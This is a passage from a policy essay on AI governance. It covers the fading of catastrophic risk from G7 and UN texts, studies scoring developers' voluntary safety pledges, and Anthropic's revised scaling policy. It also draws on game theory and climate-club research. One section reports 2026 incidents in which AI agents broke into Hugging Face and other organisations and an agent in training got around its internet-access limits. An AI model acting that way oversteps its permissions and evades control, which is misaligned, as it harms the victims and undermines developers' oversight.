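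The G7's 2023 code of conduct was more specific than anything from the summits. It asks developers to look for models that make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons easier to build, can carry out cyberattacks, or can copy themselves or train other models. It also asks developers to use outside testers as well as their own staff, and to publish reports on what their systems can and cannot do. The code is voluntary, but readers can check whether a company has published its report.

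Two years later at Kananaskis, the leaders issued a statement on getting governments and small businesses to use AI and on the electricity that data centres need. It mentioned none of the catastrophic dangers in the Hiroshima code. *G7 France*, a guide to the Evian summit, describes the Canadian summit's digital work as aimed at growth, resilience and competitiveness.

The guide expected Evian to focus on improving AI safety. Frontier AI did return there in June 2026, but largely as an economic question. In a statement on growth, the leaders cited the rapid progress of frontier models. They told their finance ministers and central bank governors to work with regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess how the models could affect financial stability, productivity and labour markets, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). That assessment would cover a large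 cyberattack on banks, but it would cover an engineered pathogen only for its economic effects.

The leaders went further in their discussions than in what they put in writing. Euronews (2026) reported that the chief executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies joined them at the summit. The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto, which tracks the G7's promises, writes that company heads had never before attended a working session of this kind. The leaders and executives discussed access to frontier models, including for trusted partners outside the United States, and cooperation against cyberterrorism and threats to national security.

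The same researchers found that digital subjects made up a smaller share of the summit's commitments than in the recent past. They attribute this mainly to the large number of commitments overall and to the crises and economic problems competing for the leaders' attention, but they consider the digital commitments strong in substance. Still, even a group of seven governments can have a crowded agenda.

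A small group that decides by unanimity also depends heavily on each member. In a speech published by the G7 Research Group, Macron said the G7 leaders had adopted nine statements unanimously at Evian. Under that rule, one government that no longer wants to mention catastrophic risk can keep it out of the text for all seven.

The United States is the government most likely to have changed the group's direction. The administration that helped write the Hiroshima code left office in January 2025, and Vance announced the new priorities in Paris the next month. But Britain, Canada, Germany and Japan had also changed leaders by the Kananaskis summit. Only Macron and Italy's Giorgia Meloni were in office for both texts, so we can't tell from the timing alone which government was responsible. The White House Accord's attention to biological and cyber threats suggests that the American position may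 have changed again since then.

The G7 record shows that a small club can lose interest in catastrophic risk without admitting new members. Size may still matter, since a group of 60 might have dropped the subject sooner or never written the code. A code for developers is also a more natural place for a list of dangers than a statement on prosperity, although the leaders chose which kind of document to write.

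### The same governments at the United Nations

The G7 governments' actions in other forums are better evidence that a forum's size matters. In March 2024, less than five months after publishing the Hiroshima code, all seven were among the 55 countries that sponsored the draft of resolution 78/265. In May, all seven endorsed the Seoul statement. The code and the Seoul statement both mention biological weapons and models that escape control, but the resolution does not.

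The closest the resolution comes to catastrophic risk is a phrase about accidents and "compound threats from malicious actors", at the end of a long sentence on digital divides, discrimination, false information and privacy. Later paragraphs encourage states to test AI systems before release but don't mention any particular danger to test for. Seven items concern help for developing countries.

These governments included the worst dangers in the texts they wrote for seven and 27 countries, but left them out of the one they wrote for 193. A change of mind is an unlikely explanation, because all three texts appeared within seven months and the American administration did not change in that time.

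Introducing the resolution, the American representative said that her country had worked on the text with more than 120 others, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good*. Some of those countries may have objected to stronger language. Or the United States may never have proposed any, because it had chosen sustainable development as the subject and wanted every state to agree. The representative spoke of "existential challenges" from AI, but her example was interference in elections. Under either explanation, the wish for universal agreement probably weakened the text. The General Assembly's long-standing focus on development may have mattered as much as the number of its members.

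Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact* reproduces the compact's zero draft, the starting point for governments' negotiations, which shows some of the bargaining. Under that draft, a scientific panel would have reported every six months and given early warning when necessary. An annual dialogue that included staff from national AI safety institutes would have promoted safety standards developed through the AI summits. A fund with a target of $100 million at its launch in 2025 would have helped countries obtain data, computing power and training.

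Before adopting the Compact, governments removed the six-monthly reports, the early warning, the role for safety institutes and the fund, but kept the panel and the dialogue.

This is a clear case of bargaining down, but it hurt developing countries as well as safety. In the same negotiation, they lost the fund, which was the draft's most concrete AI offer to them. The zero draft had no passage on biological weapons or loss of control to delete, but the negotiators did remove tools that officials might later have used against those dangers.

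In 2025 governments negotiated the rules for the panel and the dialogue, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025). The second revision, from June, mentions the non-military domain only when describing the Compact. By the fourth revision, from 17 July, negotiators had added that the activities of both bodies "are limited to the non-military domain". The Assembly settled the terms on 26 August.

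A forum limited to non-military AI can still address catastrophic risks such as a terrorist using AI to make a pathogen or a company's model escaping its operators. But the limit excludes states' own weapons programmes and the risk of an army losing control of an AI system.

### What governments ask for

The written submissions to the UN's Global Dialogue are the most direct evidence of what participants wanted before negotiations. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Companies, academics and campaigners may speak at the Dialogue, but only governments can vote in the General Assembly, so the group that put capacity-building first decides what goes into a UN resolution.

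This supports the view that a universal forum will add subjects to the agenda, though a ranking doesn't show how far apart first and second place were. Some contributors who put safety first may have been thinking of child protection or discrimination, and a government may put training first because it has nobody who could test a model. The contributors were also self-selected.

The regional breakdown of governments' priorities matters most for the choice between a club and a universal forum, because a single result for all governments cannot show whether those priorities differ. If governments with frontier developers ranked safety first and the rest did not, a club limited to those governments would start with different priorities from a universal forum. If governments everywhere ranked capacity-building first, keeping the club small would do little to keep catastrophic risk on the agenda.

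Some people who write for a developing-country audience are concerned about catastrophic risk. In *UNGA adopts first resolution on Artificial Intelligence*, written for the South Centre, a research organisation of developing countries, Munoz Tellez (2024) complained that resolution 78/265 recognised some of the risks, "though not sufficiently". She distinguished narrow AI tools from much more capable systems that might take control, and thought the risks of the latter "difficult to even conceive". This is one analyst's opinion and may not match what ministries want, but she was asking for more attention to risk, contrary to what the dilution argument would suggest.

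Capacity-building might even draw countries into a demanding agreement. Thomas Bernauer, Anna Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is There a "Depth versus Participation" Dilemma in International Cooperation?*, studied which countries joined more than 200 global environmental treaties. They looked separately at several features of each treaty, whereas earlier researchers had often treated depth as a single quantity. They expected specific obligations, monitoring and enforcement to put countries off, but expected help for members, procedures for settling disputes and a permanent organisation to attract them.

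Specific obligations reduced treaty participation, but monitoring and enforcement did not. Offers of assistance raised it substantially, and procedures for settling disputes tended to raise it too. Bernauer and colleagues concluded that governments do not necessarily need to weaken a treaty to get more countries to join.

The AI texts with the widest membership fit the finding on specific obligations, since they contain almost no duty that a government could fail to meet. The finding on assistance suggests that help for poorer countries can support a safety duty as well as distract from it. If a treaty required every member to have models tested for their ability to help with a pathogen, and richer members paid for testers in countries that had none, capacity-building would be part of the safety work. The New Delhi declaration offered a collection of shared technical tools for trustworthy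 AI, but it included no request for testing in return.

The finding on monitoring is harder to apply to AI. A government gives away little by reporting its emissions, whereas an inspector at a frontier developer might learn information the government considers strategic, as Leicht warned. The study also covers only treaties that governments concluded. If negotiators dropped strict monitoring whenever an important country objected, it would remain only in treaties where no such country minded, and so would seem not to discourage joining. Even if strict monitoring doesn't discourage countries from joining a treaty, they may not obey it.

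### A warning that states did not negotiate

The UN's scientific panel shows that a universal organisation can write about catastrophic risk when governments do not have to approve the wording. Onmanorama (2026) describes the panel as 40 leading scientists and other experts from every region, and says it launched its preliminary report on 1 July 2026. The panel warned that safeguards were lagging behind what AI systems could do.

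Five days later, governments opened the Global Dialogue in Geneva, where they focused on access to AI instead. Both groups worked within the same institution in the same week and had members from every part of the world.

The comparison is a little unfair to the governments. Experts who write a report take on no obligations and pay for nothing, so they can be frank. Ministers who repeated the same sentence might have to explain at home why they had done nothing about it.

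Governments negotiating the Compact in 2024 deleted its provision for early warning. The panel has also restored part of that function by releasing its brief on loss of human control in September 2026, though no government or developer has to act on it.

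## Do developers keep the pledges they make among themselves?

The narrowest club would contain only the companies that build frontier models. A developer can start keeping its own promise within weeks, whereas a government that signs a declaration must still get developers to change what they do. A handful of companies can also bargain more easily than 20 states. Much of the work falls to them anyway, because the company running a model is best placed to watch for dangerous requests and make the model harder to trick.

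In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) makes a related case for relying on private expertise. He argues that governments adopt new technology slowly and often fail to pay for the work they assign. His example is the American agency that enforces chip export controls, which has outdated computers and too little money despite bipartisan support for its work. He also expects private governance to spread abroad more easily, because private bodies "operate more readily across international lines" than governments.

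Ball gives no evidence for that last claim, but the 2024 Seoul summit provides some. China's government did not sign the summit's declaration, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy. Yet three Chinese developers, MiniMax, Zhipu AI and 01.ai, joined OpenAI, Google and others in making safety commitments. Ball, however, wants private bodies that are independent of the industry and licensed by government, not self-regulation. None of the companies' pledges so far has involved such a body.

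### What the companies promised

| Pledge | Companies | Main promises | Who checks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Seven at first, 16 by July 2024 | Test models for dangerous abilities, protect them from theft, share information about risks | Nobody | None |
| Frontier Model Forum, July 2023 | Four founders, six members by May 2024 | Work together on safety methods and share information | No known outside checker | None known |
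| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 20 | Set limits on severe risk, and stop if safeguards cannot keep a model within them | Each company, though outsiders can read what it publishes | None |
| Embedded evaluators, September 2026 | Anthropic, then OpenAI | Let outside evaluators work inside the company | The evaluators | None known |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Six | Monitor models, hire an outside auditor and report to a board committee | An internal team, the auditor and the committee | None |

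In July 2023 the first seven companies promised the Biden administration that they would test whether their models could help with biological or other weapons, carry out cyberattacks or act on their own. The text also covered climate research, cancer detection and education. At first it applied only to models more powerful than any yet released. When eight more companies signed in September, the White House changed this to cover models more powerful than each company's own best. Under the original wording, a company behind the leaders might have signed without taking on any obligation.

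Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the Frontier Model Forum in the same month the first commitments appeared, and Amazon and Meta joined the following May. The Forum, a non-profit industry association, publishes technical reports on how to carry out safety commitments. In March 2025 it announced an agreement on sharing information.

The Seoul commitments have the strictest wording. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes the signatories' promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. But each company chooses its own thresholds and decides whether a model has reached them.

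In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September 2026, Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate how fast it advanced, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed unilaterally to admitting evaluators, which a company can do without its rivals, unlike coordinating the industry's pace. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, agreed on the need to pace development and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. Three days later, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat.

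The White House accord followed on 29 September. Trump called it "morally binding", but it puts no federal agency in charge of compliance, according to Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord*. The signatories acknowledged that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026).

The accord gained some deadlines on 3 December, when officials met the six companies. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that each company agreed to form its internal team and hire an auditor by the end of the month. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards and will "aim" to have a board committee review compliance. Outsiders will be able to see whether a company has hired an auditor but may not learn what the auditor found,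 because the auditor reports to the board and the published wording contains no promise to release the findings.

### The compliance record

The accord is too new to have a record, but *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores companies on the 2023 commitments. It divides the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had outsiders test its model, and answers them using what the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

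The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest at 83 per cent (25 of 30 points), followed by Anthropic at 80 per cent and Google at 77 per cent. Apple, which signed a year after the first group, scored lowest at 13 per cent.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, averaging 74 per cent against 41 for the other ten companies. This is the best evidence that a small club of developers improves its members' conduct, but the members were also among the largest developers and the first to sign. Inflection signed with them in July 2023, never joined the Forum and scored only 37 per cent, which suggests that signing early does not explain the members' scores by itself, though it is only one company. The scoring also slightly favoured members, because companies earned a point on one of the 30 questions for belonging to a forum that shared information about risks.

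Companies did worst on some of the promises that matter most for catastrophic risk. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had tested their models for every danger the commitments named, and only they had arrangements to share non-public information with the government. Eleven companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero on protecting their models' weights from theft. Anyone who steals the weights can remove many of the developer's safeguards.

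Wang and colleagues give the average score for protecting model weights as 17 per cent in their summary and 22.9 per cent in their results, but the company scores they describe average 17 per cent. Some of the zero scores are unfair, because several signatories mostly used other companies' models and had few weights of their own to protect.

By contrast, all 16 companies reported what their models could do, which they would probably have done anyway to attract customers. A company can therefore score high while changing very little of what it does. Wang and colleagues did not measure what the companies were doing before they signed, and they recommend that future pledges require companies to report what they changed.

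The scoring method could also make a company look worse than it was, because a company that kept a promise without publishing evidence scored zero for it, even if it had good security reasons for staying quiet. The scores are best read as a measure of what companies could show the public. Five of the six companies behind the 2026 accord averaged 71 per cent. The sixth, xAI, had not signed the 2023 commitments.

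The Seoul commitments are easier to check in one respect, because each signatory promised to publish a safety framework explaining how it would manage severe risks. By November 2025, eight of the 20 had not done so, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. All three Chinese signatories it names were among the eight. The pledge had secured Chinese participation where governments could not, but this part of it had not changed what those companies did.

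That left 12 companies with frameworks. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research organisation GovAI, gave the same total in early 2026, so the number had probably stopped growing.

Publishing a framework does not make it a good one. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, with industries such as aviation and nuclear power as a point of comparison. The criteria covered how a company identifies risks, analyses them, reduces them and assigns responsibility for them. The scores were low, which the researchers thought might be natural in such a young field. They were more concerned that the wording was often too vague for anyone to tell whether a company had kept its commitments. (The researchers work at SaferAI, which later signed the Paris Call.)

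The frameworks may matter most through the laws they inspired. Williams and Freund write that California, New York and the European Union all built on them when they regulated frontier AI. A voluntary practice among a few companies thus became a model for binding rules, as supporters of small groups would hope. But once the law requires a company to have a framework, the company has a new reason to keep it vague.

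### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first such framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It sorted safeguards into levels and linked each level to what a model could do. If a model was about to become more dangerous than the company's safeguards could handle, Anthropic would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", in the original wording quoted by PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards.

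Anthropic dropped that promise in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February. The company now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It kept its existing safeguards. It had planned to require itself, at a later level, to have security strong enough to stop a foreign government from stealing a model, but this is now a recommendation for the industry.

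A simple example shows why a company might drop such a promise. Suppose developers A and B have each built a model they cannot yet make safe, and each can pause or continue. The numbers are each company's estimate of how well it will do, counting both safety and its market position.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A continues | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

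If B pauses, A gets 4 by continuing and 3 by pausing. If B continues, A gets 1 by continuing and 0 by pausing. A is therefore better off continuing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both continue and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each by pausing together.

A promise to pause changes this only if breaking it brings a penalty. A fine worth 2 points would be enough, because A's payoff from continuing would then fall from 4 to 2, or from 1 to minus 1. Bad publicity can act as a fine, and Williams and Freund think Anthropic's promise put its reputation at stake. But a company that can rewrite its promise in advance may face a smaller penalty than one that breaks it.

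Anthropic gives much the same reasoning. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It says this situation "has not yet arisen" but seems likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic therefore gave up the promise before any competitor had forced it to choose. The argument also suits Anthropic's commercial interest in staying at the frontier, so outsiders have reason to want someone else to judge when a pause would be useless.

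Williams and Freund say the company had a second reason. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had reached a dangerous level could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause, which gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare it. A strict promise may therefore make a company less honest about its own tests.

Anthropic still promises to delay a model in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, which it defines as ones that could fit two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will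 then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

Both promises make sense in the example. A company far ahead loses little by pausing, so the 0 in the table no longer applies. If each company can see what the other is doing and respond quickly, neither can expect to continue for long while the other pauses. The realistic outcomes are then 3 each or 1 each, so both have reason to pause.

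Neither promise covers a close race against a careless competitor, when a developer would be most tempted to cut corners and a binding agreement would be most useful. The second promise also depends on strong evidence about every relevant competitor, which companies seldom have about one another. Embedded evaluators could supply some of that evidence, but only about the companies that admit them.

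Anthropic had never promised to pause unconditionally. Williams and Freund point out that a footnote in earlier versions of its policy let it relax its safeguards, at first only in an extreme emergency, but from the second version also if a competitor was about to reach the same level of danger without equivalent precautions. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, acknowledges in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the policy had given many people the impression of a binding commitment and that Anthropic was responsible for this. A commenter on the copy posted to the forum LessWrong objected that Anthropic employees had described the policy as binding more than a dozen times.

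The new policy is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, which Anthropic signed. Signatories promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below set thresholds, and the promise makes no exception for when competitors are careless. Anthropic could reply that the commitments let each company set its own thresholds, which is one reason it is hard to show that Anthropic broke its promise.

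In place of the old promise, Anthropic offers more information. It will publish a risk report every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risks. If it goes ahead partly because other companies' models are dangerous anyway, its board and a separate trust must approve the report. About once a year, an outside reviewer will check whether the company followed its procedures. An outside body must review the substance of a report only if the report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed important details from the public version.

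Williams and Freund at first disliked the change but came to see it more favourably. They had never thought a pause likely, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. They still worry that other developers will weaken their own commitments without publishing more in return. The blogger thezvi is more critical, arguing in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic has replaced firm limits with arguments that only Anthropic has to find reasonable. On the evidence so far, his criticism applies to the whole industry, because under both the Seoul commitments and the new policy, the company that wants to release a model also decides whether it is safe enough.

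### Why developers paused in 2026

Later that year, OpenAI and Anthropic did stop some of their work. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had paused for two weeks the training meant to prepare its latest models for release, and had put off its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly set-up security tests, Anadolu Agency reported. Anthropic then halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused some riskier kinds of training for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

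OpenAI paused some of its work again in September. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent in training had got around limits on its internet access on 20 September, and that OpenAI would pause other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they worked with software tools. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model, which had not reliably stayed within set limits in internal tests.

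Incidents explain most of these pauses better than pledges do. The July break-ins came before the August pauses, and the agent's escape came before the September pause. Neither company is known to have acted because a rival had promised to do the same. Anthropic's policy does not seem to have required its pause either, since Williams and Freund found that the February version no longer mentioned cyber operations.

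Pledges probably did influence one decision by OpenAI. On 7 August, the company said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the "critical" level for cyberattacks, Reuters reported. It paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. "Critical" is a category in OpenAI's safety framework, the kind of document that the Seoul signatories had promised to write. The framework gave the company a reason to test for the danger and a category for the result, although the break-in a few weeks earlier would have made any company more cautious.

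The pauses support the claim that developers can act within weeks, which no treaty organisation could match. They are weaker evidence that a developer would give up a lead. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, so the August pauses probably delayed it by weeks at most. In the example of A and B, an incident makes continuing less attractive for a while, because a company that has just broken into someone else's computers may face lawsuits, investigations and lost customers, but the original incentives return as those worries fade.

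A break-in also has a victim who can report it. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible. If a model helped someone grow a pathogen, there might be no visible sign until an outbreak.

### Competition law and government backing

Competition law might prevent developers from pausing together, even if they wanted to. It stops rivals from agreeing to hold back products, because such agreements usually raise prices and reduce customers' choices. American courts are especially strict about agreements between competitors to limit output. EU law explicitly prohibits agreements to limit technical development, but exempts some that benefit consumers.

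An agreement among competitors can break antitrust law even if its purpose is safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work, but the US Supreme Court rejected the argument. A judge might be more lenient towards a short pause over a biological weapons risk, but a company's lawyers could not promise that.

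Ball warns that developers could run into legal trouble by exchanging safety information directly. He concludes that they need a trusted intermediary, and notes that the Frontier Model Forum already partly fills that role. Companies may still slow down on their own. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors requires no agreement with them, and OpenAI could match the offer of embedded evaluators without discussing release dates. The legal risk is greatest for the coordinated pace that Amodei proposed.

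A government could remove much of that risk by requiring every developer to delay a model that fails a test, since the companies would then be obeying the law rather than an agreement with one another. Congress could also exempt certain safety agreements from competition law. The president's signature on the White House accord probably does neither, because an exemption normally requires legislation. The accord doesn't call for any company to slow down, so it leaves open the hardest question, which is whether developers can legally agree to do so.

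Government backing could also supply the checks and penalties that the pledges lack. Under Ball's plan, a public commission would license several private regulators. A developer that chose to join one would undergo a yearly audit. In return, it would be protected from lawsuits over harm others caused by misusing its models, and it could lose that protection if it failed to comply.

Developers might choose the most lenient regulator. Ball responds that the commission could revoke a negligent regulator's licence, and every company under it would then lose its protection from lawsuits at once. This would give careful developers a reason to avoid a regulator that tolerated careless ones. The protection also weakens developers' incentive to prevent catastrophic misuse, because it reduces the threat of lawsuits. Ball suggests that lawmakers could reduce or remove the protection above a damage threshold,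 such as $500 million.

The Trump administration has so far preferred voluntary arrangements. In June 2026, the president ordered a voluntary system for examining frontier models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Officials met the leading companies in August to clear up confusion about the rules, but Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported that the rules stayed private and that smaller developers were unhappy about it. Secrecy may protect details that would help an attacker, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether anyone follows the rules and lets the largest companies discuss standards that smaller competitors cannot read.

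A federal law could bind all American developers, including those that have signed nothing. It would have less effect on a developer in China. The main reward Ball offers, protection from American lawsuits, is worth little to a company that American courts cannot easily reach.

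## What earlier clubs in climate, arms control and finance achieved

In climate, arms control and finance, governments formed small groups to try to change what other countries did. Some of these groups now cover nearly the whole world, while others attract mainly countries that already agree with them. The consequences of staying out explain more of this difference than the groups' starting size, which explains little.

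### Why voluntary groups stay small

Suppose ten states can each restrain a dangerous activity at home. A state that does so loses 3 units and gives every state, including itself, a benefit of 1 unit. A state that acts alone ends up 2 units worse off, so no state does. If all ten act, each gains 10 units and loses 3, so it ends up 7 units better off.

Four states can cooperate without outside pressure. Each receives 4, gives up 3 and gains 1. If one left, the other three would each receive 3 and give up 3, so they would gain nothing from restraint and would stop. The state that left would end up with 0 instead of 1, so it stays.

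A fifth member has no such reason to stay. It gains 2 inside the group but would gain 4 by leaving, because the other four still benefit from restraint and will carry on without it. The incentive to leave is the same in a larger group, where a tenth member would gain 7 by staying and 9 by leaving. Without outside pressure, four states gain 1 each and six free riders gain 4 each, for a total of 28, compared with 70 if all ten took part.

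A benefit reserved for members can remove the incentive to leave. A state that leaves a group of five or more saves the cost of 3 and loses only the 1 that its own restraint brought it, so it gains 2 by leaving. If membership gives each state an advantage worth more than 2, staying is the better choice whatever the group's size. A penalty of more than 2 on outsiders has the same effect. In practice group size still matters, because access to three countries' markets is worth less than access to nine.

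### Nordhaus's climate club

Nordhaus (2015) worked this idea out in detail for greenhouse gases in *Climate Clubs*. In a simple version of his model with identical countries and no penalties, the only stable groups have two or three members. Ten such countries would split into five pairs, and the average carbon price (what polluters pay for each tonne of carbon dioxide) would be a fifth of the efficient level.

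In Nordhaus's proposed climate club, each member makes its polluters pay at least an agreed carbon price, through a tax or tradable permits. Members also put a uniform tariff on everything they import from non-members, including goods that cause little pollution. Nordhaus chose a general tariff to make staying out expensive, and because most of a country's emissions come from things it never exports.

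He tested the club in a model of the world economy with 15 regions, including the United States, the European Union, China and India. He combined four carbon prices with 11 tariff rates from 0 to 10 per cent. For each of the 44 combinations, he looked for a group that no country or set of countries would want to leave or join.

| Minimum carbon price per tonne | Cut in emissions if every region joins | Who joins |
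|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | 9% | Nobody without a tariff; every region at low tariffs |
| $25 | 18% | Nobody without a tariff; nine regions at 1%; every region from about 2 or 3% |
| $50 | 36% | Nobody without a tariff; about three regions at 2%; 13 at 6% |
| $100 | 72% | Nobody without a tariff; about four regions at 9%; never all 15, even at 10% |

At a carbon price of $25, with the other rich countries already in the club, a 4 per cent tariff makes joining the better choice for the United States. Without the tariff, the country gains $7.0 billion a year by staying out and loses $1.2 billion by joining. With the tariff, it loses $8.6 billion by staying out and gains $35.5 billion by joining. All of that gain comes from the tariffs it would impose on the remaining outsiders. It would still join without that benefit, because joining would cost $1.2 billion and staying out $8.6 billion.

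At middling tariffs, a club that demanded a carbon price of $100 a tonne would produce a lower average price worldwide than one that demanded $50, because most countries would rather pay the tariff than join. A higher carbon price makes membership more expensive but doesn't raise the penalty for staying out. A club with a penalty still faces the trade-off between breadth and depth, but it can demand more before it starts to lose members.

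Nordhaus called his club an idealised blueprint. He assumed that governments would maximise national income and ignore ideology, and that they would change trade law to allow the tariffs and forbid retaliation by outsiders. He also ruled out payments between members, because any majority could keep proposing a new division of the gains that suited it better.

Critics attack the ban on retaliation more than any other assumption. In the ten-state example, suppose each member's tariff costs each outsider 0.5. An outsider that faces five members loses 2.5, which is more than the 2 it saves by free riding, so it joins, and the others follow. Now let outsiders respond with tariffs that each cost every member 0.5. A state will then join only if at least seven others already belong. In the group of four that was stable without tariffs, the six outsiders' tariffs would cost each member 3, leaving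 it 2 worse off than with no club.

Hagen and Schneider, in *Boon or Bane?*, found a threshold of this kind in a more realistic model. Retaliation breaks up a coalition below a certain size, while trade sanctions help a larger one grow. In their summary, *Trade sanctions can harm cooperation on climate protection*, they added that sanctions could cause substantial losses even when they brought in new members, and that a successful club would need both Europe and the United States.

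A later model gives more hopeful results, although it too allows outsiders to retaliate with trade taxes. In *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?*, Farrokhi and Lashkaripour (2025) let a few founders commit first, then calculated the highest carbon price they could demand with every other country still joining. If the European Union and the United States founded the club, that price would be $53 a tonne, and global emissions would fall by 18.6 per cent. With China as a third founder, the price could rise to $89 and the cut to 28 per cent, about two-thirds of what an ideal worldwide carbon tax would achieve. The European Union as sole founder could achieve about one-third.

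Both studies suggest that a club with penalties needs powerful founders. They also assume that those founders have already agreed, but agreement is the hardest part for the United States and China.

These results are harder to apply to catastrophic risk, because Nordhaus's model, like the earlier scores for five imaginary states, assumes that partial coverage gives partial protection. He noted that a catastrophic threshold would change the problem. Several different combinations of countries might keep emissions below the threshold, but any of these combinations could collapse if a few countries changed sides together. The model fits engineered pathogens even less well, because safety from them may depend on the least careful state.

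### The climate clubs that governments built

No government has tried Nordhaus's full design. In *Climate club politics*, Unger reviewed 136 publications and compared them with existing clubs. She found no club that combined binding rules with sanctions, as he proposed, or put tariffs on outsiders. The clubs mostly share knowledge, train officials and draw attention to subjects that the UN climate talks neglect.

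Some clubs have attracted members but done little to change what those members do. Members of the Powering Past Coal Alliance promise to stop using coal power, but Unger cites research showing that most had none when they joined or had already gone a long way towards ending it. Under the Global Methane Pledge, about 160 countries set a collective goal of cutting methane emissions by 30 per cent by 2030. Four years later, only a few had concrete plans, and even fewer could show verified cuts.

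As supporters of small groups would expect, members of the Climate and Clean Air Coalition, which works on methane, soot and similar pollutants, reported that agreeing on common objectives also became harder as more countries and organisations joined.

This record cannot show whether Nordhaus's penalties would work, because nobody applied them. It is better evidence that governments avoid penalties when they design a club. The European Union and the United States came closest to an exception between 2021 and 2024, when they negotiated a steel and aluminium club that would have taxed imports of high-emission steel, but they never concluded a deal. The United States wanted to keep China out. If the talks had succeeded, steelmakers in many other countries would have had to follow a definition of clean steel that their governments had not helped write.

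The G7 Climate Club shows that a club can lose its penalty before it opens. Olaf Scholz promoted the idea of a climate club in 2021 as Germany's finance minister, according to EPRS (2023), the European Parliament's research service. Nordhaus's proposal was the best-known model, and the European Union was then planning a charge on carbon-intensive imports. But Michaelowa (2022) warned in *Inclusive climate alliance* that border charges might break trade rules and make exports from the poorest countries less profitable.

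Scholz, by then chancellor, took the plan to the G7 summit in June 2022. E&E News' *Germany’s Scholz pitches ‘climate club’ at G-7 summit* reported that Sascha Müller-Kraenner, head of a German environmental group, expected the outline to omit details of carbon prices and border charges, partly because they would exclude other countries. The leaders' statement, published by the G7 Research Group, mentions carbon pricing only as one way to compare countries' policies. Some still found this version too exclusive. *A Climate Alliance for Industry Transformation*, by the climate think tank E3G, argued that the word "club" antagonised possible members and that "alliance" would be better.

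The G7 founded the club that December. Scholz said it was "not intended to be a G-7 initiative", according to PBS's *G7 establishes global club to fight climate change* (2022). Under the club's terms of reference, members should discuss better ways of measuring industrial emissions and align their standards "as far as possible" (G7 Research Group). In *G7 establishes Climate Club* (2022), the German economy ministry (BMWK) promised that developing countries that joined would get help cleaning up their industries. The club had neither the minimum carbon price nor the penalty on outsiders that had been proposed earlier.

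The club then grew to 46 members, partly because Germany recruited developing countries to make it more representative. The German environment ministry's report *Meeting in Bonn* lists Argentina, Indonesia, Kenya and Ukraine among the countries receiving support. Some of the work is practical, such as finding out which kinds of waste can fuel cement kilns. Chile co-chaired the club with Germany, and Türkiye was to succeed Chile, according to *Türkiye and Germany to Co-Chair the Climate Club* (2025) from Türkiye's Directorate of Climate Change.

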